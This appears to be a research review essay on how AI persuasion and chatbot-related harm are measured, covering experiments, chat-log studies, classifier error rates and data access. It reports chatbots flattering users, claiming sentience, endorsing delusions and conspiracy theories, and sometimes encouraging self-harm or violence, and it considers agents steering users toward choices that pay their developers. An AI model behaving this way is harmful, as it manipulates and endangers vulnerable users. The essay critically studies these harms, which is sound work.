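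Companies could learn more by keeping some users on an older version for comparison, and researchers could test the incentive directly with an experiment. They could give three copies of an open model a harmless opportunity to influence people, such as steering them toward one of two equally good puzzle games. They would train one copy on ratings of each reply, train another on ratings given after two weeks of use, and leave the third unchanged. New participants would then use one of the copies for two weeks and rate both games. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 2,500 people per group would be enough to detect a 2-point difference between any two copies. If the second copy shifted ratings more than the first, that would be direct evidence that training on longer-term ratings increases a model's influence on real people.

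## How quickly do results go out of date?

In May and June 2025, an AI system running on GPT-4o telephoned about 4,300 Americans and argued with them about government spending. OpenAI had already retired that model when news outlets reported the results in December 2026.

A persuasion experiment estimates how a particular model, in a particular form such as typed chat or a phone call, affects people with a certain amount of experience with AI. A year and a half passed between the first phone calls and the news reports, and models, their forms and people's experience with AI can all change in that time.

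### From parity to advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between AI and people (AI led by 0.02 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). Its search for studies ended in May 2025. About a year later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of their comparison with debaters and canvassers, reported that AI had a clear lead over experts. Tadepalli sees a clear trajectory in these results, from matching ordinary persuaders to beating the best.

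When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the pooled result moved from a slight human advantage to roughly zero. But the later studies also made more use of live conversation and personalisation, so the trend may reflect how researchers used the models. An analysis of several factors together found that AI did 0.49 SD worse relative to people in single messages than in conversations. The same analysis put GPT-3 models ahead of GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. It estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit chance patterns.

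The human opponents also changed. Nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis came from the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the human side was a recorded video. Matching a video shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line as outperforming a champion debater. A better test would keep the human opponents the same while the models change.

### Seven models and a campaign advertisement

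Chen, Kalla and Le, three members of the same group, came close to running that test. Their 2026 paper reports two experiments with 19,145 people from Prolific. In the first, in August 2025, four models argued either for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants or against raising the minimum wage to $15. New models came out soon afterwards, so the researchers ran the second in November. This time the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view.

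The table shows how much each chatbot raised the share of people on its side, in percentage points.

| | Tuition, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 | – |

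Only the tuition column contains a randomised comparison with an advertisement. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect by reweighting the result from their 2025 experiment (9.7 points) to match the new participants, which gave 5.9 points. The November experiment had no advertisement.

Models on sale at the same time had quite different effects. In November, Claude's effect on minimum-wage opinions was 16.7 points (13.9 to 19.5) and Grok's was 10.7 (7.9 to 13.5). The averages across both issues are much less certain because the effects varied so much with the issue and the side. Claude's interval was 8.7 to 28.6 points. A study of one model can therefore be a poor guide to competing models as well as to later ones.

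A ranking of persuasion techniques can evidently go out of date too. Half of the chatbots in these experiments had the facts-and-evidence instruction that had raised persuasion by 27% in the largest experiment by Hackenburg's team. This time the instruction gave no overall advantage in the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. On the five-point opinion scale, chatbots with the instruction did slightly better on both issues in both experiments, by 1% to 11%, so the advantage may have shrunk rather than disappeared.

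### How much of the change came from better models?

In March 2025, Chen and colleagues tested the same 43-second tuition advertisement with the same question and concluded that chatbots were about as persuasive as advertisements.

| Effect on tuition opinions | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, share in favour | 20.3 points | 20.3 points |
| Advertisement, share in favour | 19.1 points | 13.5 points |
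| Chatbot, five-point scale | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Advertisement, five-point scale | 0.51 | 0.42 |

By the first measure, the chatbots hadn't improved, and their lead came entirely from the advertisement doing worse. By the second, about half of the change came from the chatbots and half from the advertisement, though neither half is statistically significant alone.

The advertisement was identical, so its weaker effect must be due to chance or to a difference in the audience. The August participants were slightly more favourable to the policy beforehand, and people who already support a policy can't be converted to it. If the August participants were harder to persuade, a chatbot that kept its full effect must have improved, but if the advertisement's decline was mostly chance, the models may have improved very little.

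The chatbots' instructions had also changed. In the first 2025 experiment, the model had to keep each reply under 60 words. In March, with similar instructions, it wrote a median of 287 words per conversation on tuition. In August, without that limit, the median across the two issues was 614 words. Some of the gain on the five-point scale may come from letting the models write more.

Grok 4's results show how much the design matters, because the model was tested in both experiments in the 2026 paper. When it argued against the minimum-wage rise, its effect on the five-point scale was 21% larger in November than in August, while its effect on the share of people on its side was 20% smaller. Unless xAI changed the model between the experiments, these differences come from the design, the participants and chance. They are as large as many that people would readily attribute to a new model.

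Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiment is good evidence that chatbots beat this advertisement in August 2025, but much weaker evidence of why chatbots hadn't beaten it in March.

### Voice, video and agents

Most of these results come from typed chat, but the telephone experiment, by Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young and Purdue universities, tested whether a male voice persuades better than a female one. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that participants came from the survey company Verasight and first gave their views on spending on defence and on aid to the poor. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the calls lasted two to three minutes, used 14 synthetic voices and moved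 opinion toward the AI's side on average. Participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI, but the AI didn't repeat this during the call.

The sex of the voice made no overall difference. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports a penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but describes this result as exploratory and in need of further testing.

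In the October 2026 experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, people talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. Their opinions shifted by 0.37 to 0.96 points on an 11-point scale relative to the control group, depending on the model's stance. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive effects found in text persist in voice. The effect was in the same direction as in text, but neither experiment had a group that typed, so we can't tell whether speech makes a model more or less persuasive.

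AI may be less persuasive in speech than in writing because speech limits how much it can say. The spoken conversations averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, counting both speakers. That is about as many words as four or five of the AI's written replies in the comparison with human experts, which averaged 294 words each. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers held it to human speed and length, and a phone call imposes a similar limit. A pleasant voice might make up for this by winning trust. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Hu, Yu and Liang, 2025), which covers 123,946 automated calls in five field experiments, argues that the effect of a voice depends on how well it suits the situation, so one voice study may not predict another.

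A video call with an artificial face would have the same limit on words, so any extra influence would have to come from seeming more human. In text, at least, Chen and colleagues' 2025 chatbots that posed as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, were no more persuasive than those that said they were AI (a difference of 0.00 on the five-point scale, give or take 0.06).

Agents that act for a user are a bigger change, because they may not need to persuade anyone. If someone asks an agent to book a hotel and it picks one that pays the agent's developer a commission, the user may never form an opinion of the hotel, so before-and-after ratings would show no influence. Researchers would have to compare the agent's choices with those the same people make when they see all the options.

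### Warier or more trusting?

People's reactions could change even if the models stayed the same, because experience with AI can make users warier or more trusting. In 2025, Chen and colleagues thought chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust them, but they had tested only single conversations.

In an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, people who had used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks still moved by 21 percentage points in one openly persuasive conversation, so ordinary use had not made them immune. However, the experiment had no group of new users who had the same conversation, so it can't show whether the eight weeks had made people easier or harder to persuade. Repeating a study with a newer model can't show this either, because both the model and the people will have changed.

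Researchers could separate the two by keeping an old model and testing it again alongside the new one:

change in effect = (new model − old model, both tested now) + (old model now − old model then)

Suppose a model moved opinion by 9 points in 2025, and in 2027 the same model moves it by 7 points and a newer one by 10. Comparing the 2025 result with the newer model's result would show a rise of only one point, even though the newer model is 3 points more persuasive than the old one, because people have become 2 points harder to persuade. To detect a 2-point change in the old model's effect, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each of four groups (conversation and control, then and now), assuming a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings. They would also need access to the old model. Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, for example, can no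 longer be repeated with GPT-4o unless OpenAI provides access.

### Models that change during the study

Human uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task such as planning a biology experiment, have the same problem. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these studies. One had noticed a model refusing more requests than before, although its name hadn't changed. Early and late participants in a three-month study could therefore be using different systems. If the update reaches everyone at the same point in the study, the comparison with the control group can still be sound, but the result describes a mixture of versions that nobody can use again.

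Repeating a study is also expensive. An interviewee pointed out that when reviewers ask about a newer model, researchers can't just rerun the test as they would an automated benchmark, because they have to recruit new people. Interviewees proposed remedies such as guarantees from developers that a version won't change during a study, and secure access to old versions. They also suggested using the staggered release of new products as a natural experiment.

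Another interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison shifts so gradually that nobody notices how far it has moved. This could easily happen in pre-release manipulation tests. Suppose each new model is one point more persuasive than the last, and a developer tests each with 400 people. The margin of error for the difference between two models is about 3.5 points, so most tests would find no significant change from one model to the next, even though the effect would grow by 5 points over five releases. The flashcards in Google's study of Gemini 3 Pro protect against this problem if Google keeps using the same ones.

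### What a forecast would need

One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that others confuse how well AI works for a task now with how well it will work a few years after release. An experiment measures the first. To predict the second from the first, we need to know what causes the effect and have evidence that the cause grows as models become more capable.

GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation in November 2025, compared with Claude's 769, but was no more persuasive overall. This counts against the leading explanation for differences in persuasiveness, which is the amount of information a model supplies. When Chen, Kalla and Le had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations, the use of sources and numbers had no detectable association with opinion change, while suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association.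 Neither result shows cause and effect. For example, a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person is already changing their mind.

Reading speed limits the effect of this cause. At about 240 words a minute, a participant would need more than four and a half minutes to read GPT-5's replies, over half of the 500 seconds the survey allowed. A more capable model could choose better arguments, but participants couldn't read many more of them in that time.

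Model size is a poor basis for a forecast too. Hackenburg's team estimated in 2025 that a hundredfold increase in computing power adds 3.2 points. At that rate, another 10 points would take nearly a two-million-fold increase. But the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o in that experiment suggests that a change in training can add more than 3 points in a single update, which a trend line based on computing power would not predict.

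## What can chat logs and platform data show?

Chat logs contain much of what short studies leave out. The model tested in a persuasion experiment may no longer be available when the results are published, but the companies that run chatbots store what their current models write to hundreds of millions of people. These users chose the chatbot and the subject themselves, and some are deciding whether to leave a marriage or stop a medical treatment. A log can cover months, and the largest chatbots have so many users that a harm affecting only one in 10,000 still affects many people.

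A long history can also change what a message means. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In a single session this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions it could be a sign of growing danger.

However, unlike a good experiment, logs have no comparison group, seldom record what the user believed beforehand, and end when the user closes the window. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her brother is stealing from her, it replies that this sounds likely, and she thanks it. We can't tell from the log whether she was already certain, whether the chatbot convinced her, or whether she dismissed the idea later that day.

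### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. It looked for signs of disempowerment, defined as having false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't one's own, or acting against one's values. Manipulation can cause all three, but so can a chatbot that simply agrees with a user's delusion.

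A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on several scales from none to severe. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations themselves.

| What the classifier looked for | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
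| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations. Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by validating what they already thought than by inventing falsehoods.

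The second and third rows come closest to measuring actual harm. Some users wrote that they had sent a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. Others had ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But the classifier may also have flagged harmless conversations, and some users would have reached the same beliefs without Claude. The team also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow users across conversations.

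### When most alarms are false

All these rates depend on a classifier, so false alarms can distort them, just as they can distort counts of rare manipulative replies. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is truly harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
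| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. Anyone who reported the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would overstate it elevenfold. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the classifier errs:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

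Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the right answer. But if the researchers thought the false alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, they would get 0.21%, more than twice the true rate.

Sharma and colleagues' classifier must have a far lower false alarm rate than this. It flagged only 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs, so even if every flag was wrong, the rate would be about 0.076%. A low false alarm rate doesn't show that most of the flags were right, though.

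The team compared the classifier with human ratings of 50 conversations. The two agreed exactly in 74% of ratings and were within one level in 96%. An error of one level matters a good deal when counting severe cases. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the classifier rated 5% of the moderate ones as severe, those errors alone would inflate the count of severe cases by half.

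### OpenAI's weekly rates

The same problem affects the figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that the last figure amounts to 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users.

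OpenAI compares its method to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its classifier wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the estimated 560,000 users would be false alarms. The classifier will also have missed some people who were ill, which would lower the estimate.

A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, either. If the same 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.07%, which would suggest a small group with a lasting illness. If they were different people each week, the yearly figure could be as high as 3.6%, which would suggest a much larger group with brief episodes or many scattered false alarms.

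OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods change, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A lower rate next year could therefore mean that users are doing better or that the company has changed what it counts. In a later post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI adds that some risks become clear only over time, because the signals can be subtle and spread across many messages. A classifier that judges each message separately would tend to miss this slow build-up, as short studies do.

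### Nineteen people who reported harm

Some researchers have instead studied a small number of people's logs closely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many came from a support group. One participant had died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

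The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label them. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases according to the paper's chart, although one passage of the text gives 17%.

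Two researchers read every message that the classifier had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. The classifier was right about 69 of the 81 messages it flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 it flagged as violent. Both rates are much higher than the 8% in the example above, partly because these users were unusually likely to be in crisis. If ordinary users expressed violent thoughts a hundredth as often, and the classifier still raised 51 false alarms in the same number of messages, fewer than 2% of its flags for violent thoughts would be right.

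The logs are valuable because they record what the chatbot wrote at each stage of a severe case. But Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions, so we can't compare these users with people who used chatbots as heavily without becoming deluded. If chatbots flattered both groups equally often, flattery alone couldn't explain why only some users became deluded, though it might still be dangerous for people who are already vulnerable.

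The order of messages can mislead too. Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic talk may have kept people in the conversation, or people who were already attached may have been more likely both to express love and to keep talking.

A case-control study would help by comparing chat logs from people who report harm with logs from people of similar age and usage who don't. It should compare only what the chatbots wrote before any sign of delusion appeared, because the delusion itself affects later replies. If 45% of the harmed users and 30% of the others had received a certain kind of reply, about 160 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Even then, the harmed users might have prompted those replies because they were already becoming ill.

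### Are heavy users worse off because of the chatbot?

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers on logs of over 3 million conversations and received 4,076 survey replies. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with power users, who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

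Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users whose conversations were mainly in English rarely or never triggered a given classifier, such as the one for expressions of affection. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not.

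In the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, which accompanied this analysis, the heaviest users also ended up more dependent and less sociable, but they had chosen how long to talk. This self-selection can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are lonely, and the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If 30% of the lonely users and 5% of the others become heavy users, 30 of the 75 heavy users will be lonely. That is 40%, compared with 8% of the light users.

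The chatbot could even be helping. If it relieved the loneliness of ten of those 30 people, 27% of heavy users would still be lonely, more than three times the share among light users. A company that limited use because of this gap might then make people lonelier.

Following the same people over time removes differences that never change, such as a naturally anxious temperament, but not the effects of events such as a divorce, which can make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot. Phang and colleagues tracked power users for up to three months and found that emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but increased in a small group. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or events in users' lives caused the increases.

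The declines may partly be regression to the mean, because people joined the power-user group on a day of exceptionally heavy use.

Classifier errors can also exaggerate problems among heavy users. Phang and colleagues note that long conversations will produce more false positives if researchers count a conversation as emotional whenever a single message triggers the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, a 10-message conversation has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and a 500-message conversation has a 39% chance. For the platform data, the researchers applied the classifiers to each conversation as a whole, which reduces the problem.

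The mix of people in the data can change as well. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The rise may reflect a change in who rates conversations, since fewer people complain about simple failures as models improve. Suppose users rate 100 conversations a day, of which 5 have potential for disempowerment and 60 are complaints about failures. If the complaints fall to 10 and nothing else changes, the share with potential for disempowerment doubles from 5% to 10%. The team considers this explanation among several and doesn't attribute the rise to any one cause.

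### Keeping some users on an older version

Random assignment would solve most of these problems, and a company can do it on a larger scale than anyone else. When it releases a new version, it could randomly assign some users to the old one, or to a version designed to be less engaging, and compare the groups for months. Meta's engagement tests did this for a week at a time.

A comparison group also reduces the effect of classifier errors. If the new version doubled the true rate of harmful conversations from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 1.178% of conversations instead of 1.089%. Dividing the difference of 0.089 percentage points by 0.89 (the catch rate minus the false alarm rate) gives the true increase of 0.1 points. A small error in the estimated false alarm rate hardly changes this result, because the false alarms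 in the two groups largely cancel out. They wouldn't cancel if the new version wrote in a more emotional style that changed how often the classifier raised false alarms, so people would still need to check a sample from each group.

As in the multi-week trials, dropout could make a harmful version look safe. The company would have to compare everyone it assigned to each version and survey those who stopped using the chatbot, since logs can't show what happened to them after they left.

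Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about, and opt in to, experiments on their emotional well-being. Requiring users to opt in would make the sample less representative, but randomly assigning the volunteers to groups would still allow a sound comparison for people like them. The sample could also still be large enough. If 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users agreed, there would be about 9 million volunteers. Detecting a rise of one-tenth in the weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania, from 0.07% to 0.077%, would take about 2.4 million people per group.

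An experiment on the social network X shows why it matters when the comparison starts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved some political opinions, such as those on the war in Ukraine, in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

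The researchers think the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that its influence persisted after it was switched off because people kept following those accounts. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed which party people identified with.

A chatbot could have similarly lasting effects through the facts it has stored, the habits its users have formed or the friendships they have neglected. If a company moved existing users back to an older version and saw no improvement, it might wrongly conclude that the newer version had no effect. It would learn more by assigning people to a version before they first use the new one, and more still by assigning new customers, who haven't used any version.

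The researchers who studied X didn't need the company's cooperation, because X lets users choose between the two feeds. Outside researchers could run a similar experiment on any chatbot setting that users control, for example by paying a random half of a group of volunteers to leave memory off for two months. But only the company that runs the chatbot can keep an old model available or give some users a differently trained model.

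### Early measures and late harm

Even a company with a comparison group may not want to wait a year for results. It could use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one. For instance, if users who are satisfied after a week tend to be doing better after a year, the company might judge each new version by satisfaction after a week.

For this to work, the new version must affect the late outcome only through the early measure, and the relationship between the two must stay the same. Otherwise:

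late effect = early effect × usual relationship + effect by other routes

Suppose each extra point of satisfaction usually goes with an extra half point of well-being a year later, and a new version raises satisfaction by 4 points. The company would predict a 2-point gain in well-being. But if the new version also leads people to see their friends less, and this lowers well-being by 3 points, well-being falls by 1 point overall. The company would miss this loss if it measured only satisfaction after a week.

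In a well-known cautionary case from medicine, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because those heartbeats predict death. A large randomised trial of some of these drugs found that they suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more of the patients who took them died.

Training a system to raise the early measure makes this kind of failure more likely. Satisfaction might at first predict well-being because people are mostly satisfied when a chatbot helps them. If training then makes the chatbot more flattering, as happened with the GPT-4o update, satisfaction becomes a worse guide to how people will be doing in a year. In a harmless example, Meta used heart emojis as an early sign of continued use, and training on them produced unwanted goodbyes.

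The Claude data suggest that users' approval is a poor early measure of some harms. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those where the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, perhaps because people who believe something false don't feel misled. Approval was below average when users had acted against their own values, since the signs of this often included regret. The ratings covered whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe how the same people would have rated a better reply.

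Training doesn't necessarily turn this approval into worse behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering. The model therefore didn't strongly favour such replies, but training with it wouldn't reliably remove them either.

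A company could check whether an early measure predicts later well-being by looking back at many past updates. If the updates that raised the measure most after a week also improved well-being most after a year, the measure would be a reasonable guide to the next update's effect. The company should then keep the measure out of training and repeat the check regularly.

### Who gets to see the data

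Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies own most of the long-term data from ordinary chatbot use. Outside researchers have a few other sources.

| Source | What researchers can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company statistics | Trends in overall use | Individual histories and what happened to people |
| Company research papers | Rates in large random samples | Access to the conversations, so outsiders can't check the results |
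| Transcripts that users publish | What some real conversations look like | Conversations that people prefer to keep private |
| Logs that users donate | Full exchanges, sometimes with interviews | People who don't volunteer |

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. Such figures can't show whether anyone became dependent. Sharma's and Phang's teams both published their classifier instructions, so other researchers can apply the methods to their own logs, but they can't repeat the analysis on the original conversations.

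Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to chat logs. They can contain medical details, accounts of affairs and the secrets of people who never used the chatbot. Removing names may not be enough, because a detailed account of a divorce can identify the couple.

But companies that study themselves also decide what to measure, what counts as harm and what to publish. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its update had reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, using its own definition of "undesired". It consulted outside clinicians, who agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, so even experts sometimes disagreed about what a good reply looks like.

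Companies may also have reason not to look for harm, because finding a high rate of it could damage their reputation or be used against them in court. OpenAI reports that a California court has grouped a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. According to an account on the MIT Media Lab's website, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its work with MIT.

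These interests don't make the published results false. Anthropic employees reported that users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, and OpenAI's researchers reported that its heaviest users were more dependent, though neither finding makes their employer look good. Studies that a company never runs or never publishes are a greater worry, because outsiders can't correct for results they don't know exist.

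Outsiders can test some safeguards. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found failures in the alerts meant to warn parents, as OpenAI was releasing its first report on teenagers' use. Such tests can show that a safeguard fails, but not how many teenagers it failed in ordinary use. Outside researchers can also have ties to the companies. Moore and colleagues disclose a gift from OpenAI and free use of OpenAI's and Google's models.

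Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure systems. They also want companies to publish their safety research whatever the results. Outsiders could also analyse long-running comparisons without reading any conversations. They could register the outcomes to be measured before the experiment starts, then write the analysis code and have it run on the company's servers, which would release only totals for each group. An auditor would still have to check that the company had assigned users at random and included all of them in the analysis.
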